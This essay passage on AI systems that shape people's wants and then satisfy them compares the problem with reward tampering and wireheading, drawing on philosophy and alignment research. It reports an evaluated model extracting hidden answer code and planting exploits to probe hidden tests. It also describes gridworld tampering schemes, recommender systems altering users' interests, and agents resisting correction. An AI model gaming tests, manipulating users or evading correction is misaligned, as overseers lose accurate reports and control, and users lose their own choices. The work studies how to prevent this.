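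Berlin distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes negative liberty as being about how many doors are open to a person, and positive liberty as more about going through the right doors for the right reasons. Berlin rejects defining negative liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, because a person could then become free by having fewer wishes. By that definition, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" could also free people by conditioning them to give up their original wishes and embrace the way of life he has designed for them. Berlin says the tyrant or persuader would make them feel free, but would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom".

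The philosopher Philip Pettit develops this argument in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). He traces the rival view to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a closed tennis court is no obstacle to a man who has decided not to play. On that view, a prisoner who wants to leave becomes free if he comes to prefer his cell. Pettit finds it absurd that anyone could gain freedom merely by adapting their preferences to their constraints. The prisoner is free to choose between staying and leaving only if both are open to him, whichever he prefers.

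This is a good argument for replacing the match test with the counterfactual test, but it doesn't show that the counterfactual test is enough. The prisoner's wants adapt to a locked gate, but the wants of the compliant shaper's islanders have not adapted to a constraint, because the islanders can still have either future when they vote.

Pettit goes further, arguing that if a prisoner can't free himself by adapting his wants, he can't free himself by charming the warder into unlocking the gate either, because the warder could still lock it again at will. Freedom therefore requires that nobody have such power over one's options. The island's system has this power because it does the building, but Pettit's warder threatens the prisoner's choice by controlling the gate, not his wishes. A later section considers an AI system that could change people's wants but has not done so.

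The philosopher Jon Elster raises a similar problem for welfare in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He asks why satisfying individual wants should be the criterion of justice when those wants may be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice". In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would find no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour because he expects to go without them. Elster points out that this makes it hard to justify withholding the grapes by appealing to the fox's preferences.

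Elster calls preferences of this kind adaptive. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists who deliberately train themselves to want what the world offers. They want their desires to fit the world, whereas the fox's desires change through a mechanism that works behind his back. Holton also describes Elster's more general complaint against utilitarianism, that with infinitely adaptive preferences anything we do will satisfy them. To put this in symbols, let h(O) be the ranking that people come to hold when they expect outcome O. If their preferences adapt completely, then

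top(h(O)) = O for every outcome O.

Every outcome then passes the match test, so the test gives no guidance about which one to bring about.

The fox's exclusion still fails the counterfactual test, because he could not have had the grapes even if he had kept wanting them. The test detects sour grapes, where the expected outcome changes the preference, but not the island case, where the system changes the preference and the preference then determines the outcome.

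Adaptation may still be good for people. Someone who has stopped longing for what they can't have is at least spared the frustration. *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction* defends the claim that satisfying wants is good against the objection from adaptive preferences. If that defence succeeds, the fox may be doing well without his grapes. But he has no more control over whether he gets them than before.

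### Power that leaves no grievance

Political theorists encountered the problem of manufactured wants when they tried to measure power. *Power and Luck*, an article criticising rational-choice accounts of power, discusses the political philosopher Brian Barry's definition of power as a person's ability to change outcomes in the direction they desire. Like the counterfactual test, this definition distinguishes power from luck, but it takes the person's desires as given. The islanders who vote for the city therefore have power by this definition, even though the compliant shaper persuaded many of them to want the city.

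Lukes (2005), in *Power*, whose first chapter reprints his 1974 book, considers how power can shape these desires. Some political scientists had studied power by seeing who wins when people openly disagree. Others pointed out that powerful people can also keep grievances from ever coming up for decision. Lukes adds a third dimension of power, which is shaping what people believe and want so that they accept their position and have no grievance. He suggests that this may be the most effective kind. If he is right, the absence of conflict doesn't show that nobody is exercising power.

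Lukes uses Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana to show how one might study this. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, did not act until 1962. The company hardly had to campaign, because its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from being raised. The case is better evidence that a company can keep an issue off the agenda than that it can change what people want. But the comparison with East Chicago gives some evidence of what Gary might have done without a single dominant employer.

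In 1974, Lukes held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. But if the powerful have shaped what people want, people's interests can't simply be whatever they say they want. Lukes turned to "real interests", roughly what people would choose with some independence from that power. Evidence of what they would choose is hard to find. One can look at what people do when they can escape a hierarchy, and Lukes mentions members of India's lowest castes who converted to religions that preached equality. But a religion also shapes what its converts want, so their choice may not reveal preferences free of influence.

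Berlin had already warned that talk of real selves can be used to excuse coercion. A ruler who claims to know what his subjects would want if they were wiser can ignore what they do want and coerce them in the name of their own true wishes. Berlin accepts that one person may know better than another what is good for the other, and that coercion for someone's own good may sometimes be justified. He objects to the further claim that the coerced person has thereby chosen what is good for them, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation".

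Using Berlin's distinction, Lukes can say that the powerful have harmed people's interests without saying that those people secretly chose something else. But someone must still decide what those interests are. This is fairly easy in the pollution case, since few people want to be poisoned. It is much harder to decide whether a thousand people would be better off in a city or in villages.

We may not need to decide whether an outcome is better for people in order to judge whether they controlled it. Lukes later gave up the view that power has to work against people's interests, and came to treat it as a capacity that can also benefit those subject to it. If the system moves all the islanders to a city that really is better for them, his earlier definition implies that it has exercised no power over them, even though it has settled where they will live. To show that the islanders lacked control,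 one would have to show that the result depended on the system's choice and not on theirs, but not that the villages were better.

### Governments that lead the opinion they follow

A standard way to judge a democracy is by whether policy responds to public opinion. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) describes social choice theory as the view that politics is a search for the best compromise between private interests that are given in advance, with the secret vote as the decisive act. If preferences are given in advance, it makes sense to measure a government by how well it follows them.

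But governments also try to change what voters want. Suppose that in January a president wants to build a road that 30% of voters support. After three months of speeches, 60% support it, and in June the president builds it. A researcher who compares opinion in March with policy in June will find that the government did what the majority wanted. The figures would be the same if the president had been indifferent and the voters had changed their minds on their own. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would need to know what the president wanted in January and why the voters changed their minds.

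Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that American politicians who seem to follow public opinion are often using polls to find the words and arguments that will win support for policies they already favour. They call this crafted talk, and they say politicians use it to pursue their own goals while appearing responsive. One of their main cases is the fight over President Clinton's health care plan in 1993 and 1994, in which the White House and its opponents used research on public opinion to shape their messages.

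The plan failed, a reminder that politicians who want to shape opinion can't always do it. Clinton faced opponents with their own pollsters and advertisements, much as Hayek's producers face competitors. Such competition makes it harder for any one politician to settle the outcome by persuasion, but it doesn't guarantee that the public forms its own view, since both sides may be using slogans to sway it.

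Lisa Disch's *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) argues that citizens form many of their political preferences in response to what politicians, parties and advocates tell them, and that this is a normal part of democratic representation. A group such as "commuters" or "taxpayers" may begin to see itself as having common interests only after someone claims to speak for it. If so, leaders' influence on opinion isn't evidence of manipulation, and it makes little sense to judge a government only by how well it follows the preferences citizens had before leaders influenced them.

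Disch proposes judging representation by what she calls reflexivity, which is roughly how far the political process draws out and takes account of objections from the people it represents, including objections they have not yet voiced. This standard depends less on where preferences came from than on whether people can contest the claims leaders make about them. Like Hayek's defence of a taste for novels, it avoids condemning everything people learn from one another.

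The standard is harder to apply if a system that makes claims about people can also remove their objections before they voice them. The compliant shaper could invite objections at a public meeting every week. If it had already persuaded the likely objectors, a quiet meeting would be little evidence of whether people were free to contest its plan. The persuaded voters may have been right to change their minds. If a government convinces people to support a vaccination programme that saves their lives, they are better off. But we still cannot tell from the government's agreement with the polls how much the public determined the policy.

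### How far the earlier cases fit AI

A self-ratifying AI system resembles each of these cases in some way, but it lacks features that the older arguments sometimes rely on. The table compares the cases with the compliant shaper, assuming the shaper is the only system of its kind on the island.

| Earlier case | What the AI case shares | What the AI case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's drug | One party creates a want and provides for its satisfaction | A lasting preference against having the want |
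| Galbraith's producers | The process that satisfies the want helped create it | Many producers promoting different things |
| Elster's fox | The want fits the outcome because of an influence that the person may not notice | An option that is closed whatever the person wants |
| Lukes's third dimension | Nobody objects, because power has changed what people want | Any need for the result to harm people |
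| Responsive politicians | Policy follows an opinion that its makers shaped | Established rivals who campaign for the other side |

Whether the protections that the table lists as missing are in fact missing depends on the design of the AI system and the society around it. A system that shapes preferences only weakly might leave people with a lasting dislike of what it had done to them. Islanders could set up a second system to argue for the villages, or a newspaper that the first system doesn't influence. These would restore some of the protection that consumers and voters have in the cases described by Hayek and by Jacobs and Shapiro.

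An AI system may also lack the motives that made the earlier cases easy to recognise. Advertisers want sales, and politicians want to win elections or enact their programmes. The shaper's preference for the city might come from its makers' instructions, but it might equally be an accident of training that benefits nobody. The islanders would then have no interested party to suspect.

Galbraith's argument is the closest in structure to the circularity objection. In reply, Hayek identified the most important fact, which is how much any one source determines what people want. Neither of them had to say how to distinguish a learned want from an imposed one. Some philosophers look for the difference in a preference's history. A later section examines that approach, along with the difference between advice and manipulation.

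## How this differs from wireheading

AI researchers have long worried about wireheading, in which an agent raises its measured reward by tampering with the measure instead of doing what its designers meant the measure to track. The idea goes back to brain-stimulation experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes how rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre quickly became addicted to pressing a button that stimulated it, and forgot to eat and sleep.

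Wireheading leaves someone without what they want, whereas an AI system that changes people's wants can go on to satisfy the new ones. The two can look alike because both succeed by altering the standard of success.

### Tampering with a reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries actions and learns which ones raise its total reward. A rule called the reward function assigns each situation a number, which is the agent's reward. In Everitt and Hutter's main example, an agent moves objects around a grid. It gets a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock there, because its user wants diamonds and dislikes rocks. If the grid holds one diamond and three rocks, the best the agent can do without tampering with its rewards is to bring in the diamond and leave the rocks outside, for a reward of 1.

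An agent that exploits a mistake in the reward function is gaming its reward. Tampering goes further, because the agent changes the process that produces the reward. Everitt and Hutter describe three ways to do this:

- Reward-function tampering: the agent reaches the program that computes its reward and changes the value of a rock from −1 to +1. It then brings in everything and scores 4, but one diamond and three unwanted rocks are worth −2 to the user.
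- Feedback tampering: the agent learns its reward function from what people tell it. It can ask an expert, who reports truthfully what the user wants, or a fool, who approves of everything. If it asks the fool, it can again bring in everything and score 4.
- Input tampering: the agent glues a picture in front of its camera, so that the reward function registers a finished task. A picture of four diamonds would earn 4 points even if the agent had moved nothing.

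A 2021 revision of the paper, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, treats feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) had already studied input tampering in a more abstract form. It places a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. When the world sends an observation e, the agent receives d(e), where d is a program the agent can rewrite. At first d passes everything on unchanged. But if the reward is part of the observation, the agent can set d to show the maximum reward of 1 forever.

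An agent may not be sure that it has such a box. Let q be the probability it gives to having one, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least q. Leaving it alone is worth at most qr + (1 − q), even if we assume that the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

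q > 1/(2 − r).

If the average reward for honest work is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%. If the average is 0.9, the threshold is about 91%, so a higher reward for honest work delays the incentive but doesn't remove it.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent with a goal, if it recognises success only by what it observes, could feed itself observations that look like success. An agent that tries to predict its observations could feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Of the four agents they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because the box hides the world it is trying to learn about.

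### Where influencing people fits in

Everitt and Hutter count influencing the person who gives feedback as feedback tampering. In one of their examples, an AI system runs a city and learns the residents' preferences through a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon approves all its own actions. In another, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife. In a third, a social network erodes a user's intellectual integrity until he likes whatever it shows him.

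These systems all get better feedback, but they do different things to people. The city's system forges answers without changing what residents want. The robot gives its user a false belief about the afterlife that leads her to ask for rocks, although she would still prefer diamonds if she set the afterlife aside. The social network changes what its user likes, and only this can produce the self-ratifying control that the circularity objection describes.

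Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that the social network isn't tampering with a reward function. A recommender system usually has a fixed rule that converts clicks or likes into reward. The user is part of the system's environment, and the user's interests help determine which recommendations lead to clicks. Changing those interests leaves the reward function unchanged. They call this user tampering, and class it as "transition tampering" because it alters how the environment responds to the system's actions.

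The right classification depends on how the system works. If it learns what to pursue from people's reactions, then changing those reactions changes its reward function, as Everitt and Hutter describe. If it just counts clicks, Kasirzadeh and Evans are right. More important for the circularity objection, the usual picture of reward-function tampering includes an intended reward function that the agent's actions cannot affect. The grid agent's user still dislikes rocks whatever the agent does to its program. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a media user's interests are not independent in this way, because the recommendations help form them.

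### How changing the user closes the gap

Suppose the grid agent could also get its user to like rocks as much as diamonds, and its reward depended on her new preferences. The table compares this with the honest plan and with each kind of tampering.

| What the agent does | Agent's reward | Value to the user, by what she wants at the end | Value to the user, by what she wanted at first |
|---|---|---|---|
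| Brings in only the diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes the reward program and brings in everything | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Asks the fool and brings in everything | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Shows its camera a picture of four diamonds and moves nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the user like rocks and brings in everything | 4 | 4 | −2 |

In the three tampering cases, the agent's reward is higher than the value to the user, so we can say that the agent has failed because the reward no longer measures what it was supposed to measure. When the agent changes what the user wants, the reward equals the value to her. The last column still shows a loss, but to rely on it we have to decide that what she wanted at first counts for more than what she wants now.

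A wireheading agent tampers with a proxy for what someone else wants, without changing what that person wants. It may also leave the rest of the world unchanged, like the agent that only holds up a picture. A preference-shaping system changes the wants themselves and then has to satisfy them, as the island's compliant shaper does when it builds the city. It also doesn't have to deceive anyone. A wireheading agent's score misleads whoever relies on it, but the islanders know what they want and know they have it, and the campaign that changed their minds may have contained only true statements.

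*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on a smaller scale. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than continually encouraging healthy habits. It therefore ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up "truly satisfied", even though she might have been horrified at the start to learn the outcome. Someone checking whether the assistant's score matched her satisfaction would find nothing wrong.

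The mathematics doesn't show whether such a change is bad, either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. They note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. For instance, Bob might be a reluctant pupil who comes to love the piano. We prefer one story to the other because of what we know about conspiracy theories and pianos, which isn't included in the mathematics.

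Looking for signs of agency does not help much. One proposal, Vingean agency, is that we recognise an agent when we can predict where it will end up better than how it will get there. The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out that someone brainwashed by an AI into wanting paperclips could still meet this condition if their plan for making paperclips was clever enough.

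Failure is easier to identify when the system can't influence the standard it is judged by, as in many current tests of AI. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) warns that language models increasingly evaluate their own work, which could give them control over their reward. Models also find ways around tasks that someone else scores. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and elsewhere it planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal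 information about the hidden tests.

If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The examples it describes look more like gaming than tampering, in Everitt and Hutter's terms, because the model exploited weak points in the tests without rewriting the scores.

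METR may not know how capable the model is, but it can say that the model cheated, because the model broke the rules of the task without changing what METR wanted. To resemble the compliant shaper, the model would have had to convince METR's staff that finding hidden answers was the skill they wanted to measure. They would then have counted those attempts as successes, and a critic would have had to appeal to their earlier view or object to how the model had changed it.

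### Cases near the border

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to make her enjoy vegetables, and it succeeds. She now wants vegetables and gets them, so there is no gap here either, but few people would object. The lack of a gap is therefore no fault in itself. It means only that her satisfaction can't tell us whether the change was a good one, and if we approve, it is probably because she asked for it. (A later section considers whether her approval is enough when the AI may have influenced that too.)

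A change that the user requests can also come close to wireheading. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to take away her worry about her health without changing her diet. If she wanted only peace of mind, she gets it. But if she valued the worry because it kept her healthy, she has done to herself roughly what the grid agent did to its reward program.

The best-known case of satisfaction without achievement comes from Nozick, whose theory of knowledge underlies the tracking condition. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines an experience machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects us to refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

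For someone who wants to write a novel, the machine is a delusion box. They still rank writing a novel above seeming to write one, and they haven't written one, so there is a gap between what they want and what they have, even though they can't see it. The match test detects this gap because it compares people's rankings with the actual outcome, not the one they believe happened. If the island's system built the city but gave everyone convincing visions of their old villages, those who wanted the villages would still not have them.

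The case changes if an AI first persuades the person to care only about experiences. Life in the tank then gives them what they want, so the gap is gone. The same electrodes can therefore be part of a delusion or a satisfied life, depending on what the person wants when the machine is switched on.

A system might also change what people report without changing what they want. Suppose the island's system runs no campaign, but words the ballot so confusingly that 600 people vote for the city when only 300 want it. If it then builds the city, 700 people get a future they did not want. This is feedback tampering, and we can say exactly what went wrong. Yet the official record would look the same as the compliant shaper's, showing that 600 people voted for the city and the system built it. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to ask again in plainer words, or see how many people tried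 to go back to their villages. This evidence might fade, since people who voted for the city by mistake may start to defend it and end up wanting it.

### Judging by the current reward function

The standard remedy for reward-function tampering is to make the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. At time t, the agent considers each available plan, simulates the situations S that the plan would lead to, and picks the plan with the highest total

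Σ R(S_k; θ_t), summed over the future times k.

Here R is the reward and θ_t is the current settings of the reward function. An ordinary agent would use θ_k, the settings in force when each reward arrives, so it could gain by changing them. In the grid, changing the value of a rock and then bringing in everything scores 4 by the later settings but −2 by the current ones, so an agent that uses θ_t has no reason to choose that plan.

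The agent must be able to use the reward function to evaluate situations it has not yet reached. Learning to predict future rewards isn't enough, because an agent that has once discovered tampering by chance may correctly predict that tampering will increase its reward.

People sometimes apply a similar remedy to themselves. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends judging by what one cares about now, such as one's health and relationships. Someone who turns down an addictive drug for the sake of their family judges life as an addict by what they want today, not by what they would crave later. Heathwood did much the same when he turned down the billionaire's pill.

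Even for machines, the remedy has drawbacks. An agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later actions has an incentive to keep the old one, and may resist its user's corrections. In a version of the grid where the expert and the fool chase the agent, such an agent runs from both. An agent that ignores the effect of future changes doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't prepare for it either. Everitt and Hutter imagine one that could start an unstoppable diamond-making process. Even if it predicts that its user will want only a million diamonds, it starts the process because its current reward function rewards every diamond.

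These costs are greater when the current standard is a person's own wants. If the island's system judged its plans by what most islanders wanted at the start, it would have no reason to campaign for the city. But if it foresaw that they might change their minds on their own, it might keep them away from anything that could persuade them, such as visitors from other cities. If it ignored that possibility, it might commit them to fifty years in the villages with no way out. The designers of the grid agent can hold its reward function fixed and correct it later, because the function only stands in for what someone else wants. A person's wants don't stand in for anything else, and people need to be able to revise them as they learn.

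The forum post about paperclips draws a related contrast between people and an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI has an obvious reason to keep that goal, since there will be fewer paperclips if it changes. People are often still finding out what they want from life, and would lose something if an assistant held them to their first answer.

Kasirzadeh and Evans examine how the remedy might work in a recommender system. Its designers would first build a model of what a user likes, then reward the system for the engagement this model predicts, regardless of what the user clicks on. The system would gain nothing by changing the user's interests. But if the user became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep recommending it as rarely as before. Updating the model from the user's clicks would fix this, but would also restore the incentive to change the user's interests. The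 designers would need to know which changes the recommendations caused and which would have happened anyway. A later section covers attempts to distinguish the two.

Everitt and Hutter also discuss a more radical remedy, in which the agent treats what the user wants as an unknown fact and feedback only as evidence about it. Such an agent learns nothing from the fool, because it knows that he approves of everything. It also can't plan to push its estimate in a chosen direction. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the user likes rocks, it must expect its later estimate to average 50% under any plan. Designers would have to describe correctly how feedback depends on what people want and on the circumstances, which Everitt and Hutter consider difficult. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can't change the fact it is estimating. If it could persuade the user to like rocks with a 90%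 success rate, it could plan to raise its estimate from 50% to at least 90%, and the new estimate would be correct.

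## Judging by preferences the AI has not touched

The compliant shaper passes the counterfactual test because the test uses whatever preferences people hold when the system delivers. An obvious fix is to also require that outcomes follow preferences the AI system did not produce. Designers then have to specify which preferences those are, and the simplest answer is the ones people had before the system started work.

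### What people wanted at the start

An island system that must serve people's original wants has nothing to gain from a campaign to change them, just as an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function gains nothing by changing that function.

Carroll and colleagues state the rule for an AI system that serves one person. The person's state of mind at time t, written θ_t, determines how they rate what the system does. Under the rule, the system judges every action, however late, by θ₀, the person's state of mind at the start.

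People can start with preferences they would later be glad to lose. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of, then trains to earn that approval over many conversations. If Charlie approves of unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. Or suppose Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the system arrives. The best policy by his initial preferences is to keep showing him such material. If he stops believing the theories, the best policy is to win him back, even though he now wants to be left alone. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the system keeps him believing the theories, he will probably ask to stay that way.

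Following the rule can also change the person whose initial preferences it protects. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to try. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, even though he rates each further period of that life at −10. The assistant does not aim to change his preferences, but they change because living as a poet makes him dislike it.

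### What people would have wanted without the AI

Charlie's case suggests letting the standard move as his wants would have moved without the chatbot. To make this precise, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has a policy of doing nothing, written here as π₀, and define two terms:

- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequence of states of mind θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that results if the system follows π₀.
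- A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution, so that P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

Their "natural shifts" objective rates each moment by the preferences the person would probably have had then if the system had done nothing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Charlie, left alone, would have come to doubt his unhealthy thoughts by spring. The chatbot gets +1 for encouraging those thoughts if he would still have approved, and −1 if he would not. Encouragement in spring then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so the chatbot stops. It also can't raise its score by persuading him to approve again, because the 80% is estimated for a world in which it never spoke to him.

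But people often turn to a therapist because they do not expect to change on their own. If Charlie would have kept approving of his unhealthy thoughts without the chatbot, a chatbot following this objective would keep encouraging them. Carroll and colleagues accept that using the objective means giving up on helping people improve more than they would have alone. The objective also gives the wrong result for Derek. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition and done nothing about it, so his natural wants are the same as his initial ones, and the assistant again makes him a poet.

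The natural-shifts rule also has a problem when people's actual wants have already changed. Suppose the island's system never campaigns, but its ordinary work, such as building a coastal road, leaves 600 people wanting the city. Without the system, 700 would still have wanted the villages. The rule therefore keeps the villages, and the majority who now want the city do not get it because of what the islanders would have wanted without the system. The outcome also fails the original counterfactual test, since it would stay the same even if the islanders' actual wants changed.

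### Forbidding any departure

If an outcome has to fit both what people want and what they would have wanted, the straightforward way to guarantee this is to keep the two the same. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider an objective that serves people's wants as they are at each moment, but allows only those policies for which

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

Judging by preferences the AI has not touched stops the compliant shaper's campaign. It also protects Derek from a life he would hate, although he keeps an ambition that nobody helps him pursue.

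The drawback is that this objective permits very little. The two distributions must be equal, and Carroll and colleagues define a state of mind to include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A chatbot that cheers Charlie up for an afternoon therefore breaks the rule. So does one that tells him when the next bus leaves, if knowing this affects how he rates anything the chatbot does. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

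Allowing small departures would make the rule more practical, but a small departure can decide a close vote. If 520 islanders want the villages, converting 21 of them is enough to reverse the result.

Max Harms proposed a similar stopgap in 2024 while trying to define an AI that leaves people able to correct it. His formula measures how much power the AI's policy gives people, compared with its doing nothing. It multiplies that by a score from 0 to 1 for how closely people's values resemble those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. Without this score, the AI might increase people's power by replacing their values.

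In a passage quoted in the forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Harms calls the comparison a bad choice because it discourages the AI from helping people change their values in ways they would want on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He knew of no better formalism. He also worried that the AI might brainwash people into unlearning whatever they had learned because of the AI, since that would bring their values back towards the baseline. He has since attached a warning that the formalism is critically flawed.

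The comparison also penalises an AI for protecting people's values. If a foreign company's advertising would have turned the islanders against their villages, an AI that shields them from it makes their values differ from the baseline. Harms proposes comparing over a very short time, by asking what people would value if the AI froze for a minute. An AI that has spent years helping people resist manipulation then scores well, because a minute's pause would not change what they value.

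A short comparison misses slow change, however. Suppose side effects of the system's work lead 5 more islanders each month to prefer the city to the villages. Each new comparison starts from preferences the system has already shifted, so each change looks small. After 41 months, 205 people have changed their preference, and the villages have lost their original majority of 700.

### Learning that the AI cannot steer

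The rules so far fix which wants count. Another approach is to change how the system finds out what people want. When a system acts on its goal while still learning it from people, it may gain by tampering with their feedback. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent this:

- A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the system should expect to learn, averaged over everything it might find out, is the same whatever it does.
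- A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system's actions can reveal but not alter.

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to value and treats the answer as final. A child who values banking gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, and a child who values medicine gets a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would say.

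| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

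When the child knows that the parents disagree, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. The child will even give up a point to make that choice, asking the mother and getting 9, although a future banker and a future doctor would each have done better by asking the father. When the answers are independent, the child can't shift the average either way, but the choice of parent still matters in any family where the two disagree. Asking simply uncovers a fact only when the parents always agree.

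Being unriggable is not enough, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play, and the agent gets a point if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it gets the point if its side loses, but it can't change which side it plays. The chance that its goal is for white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

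In simulations, Armstrong and colleagues also found an agent that avoided asking its parents what its goal should be. The agent moved around a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Both parents would have said "doctor", but as long as the agent asked neither, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so it went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by this unresolved goal but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. An AI system could likewise do better by its current goal if it avoids consulting people whose answer it can already predict.

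Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable, using the example of a message in an envelope. If an AI is told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in the envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it is told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody turned it on, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the other message would have been. On the island, a system built this way would serve the wants that people would have had without it. This method makes the system pursue the natural-shifts standard, so it has the same problem with Charlie and Derek.

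It also requires people to get a lot right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, meaning that the AI can steer it. Designers must therefore choose between a process that the AI can't steer and one that they can correct when they notice a mistake.

More recent work tries to ensure that people can still correct an AI. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper updates to its goal or to avoid shutdown. The method has the AI predict how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates at no cost. The AI then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, one decision at a time. Because the prediction assumes that no update will come, blocking one would gain the AI nothing. A version for the 2026 machine-learning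 conference ICML reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds, and in language models when applied through their prompts. The method would let people change the AI's goal when their own preferences change, which reduces the danger of lock-in. But an AI that accepts an update may still have shaped the preferences of the people who request it.

### No reason to influence, but influence all the same

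*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the AI's reason to affect people's preferences, while leaving it free to affect them. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want from it and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

A path-specific objective gives the AI credit only for effects that do not run through the delicate part. To score an action a, designers compute the reward it would bring if the delicate part Z turned out as it would have under some default action ā:

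score of a = expected reward from doing a, with Z as it would have been under ā.

For instance, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to get the larger reward. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score each plan as if the person stayed on the path, pushing them doesn't clear the way in the scoring, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the calculation starts from where the person now is.

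A path-specific objective removes an agent's incentive to change people's preferences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an agent has this kind of incentive to affect something if it would gain from choosing that effect separately from its other effects. Under a path-specific objective, the agent would gain nothing from setting people's preferences separately, but it may still change them while pursuing something else.

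Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked came back more often. An ordinary system gradually encouraged predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and they did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Random recommendations also caused some drift, but an accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

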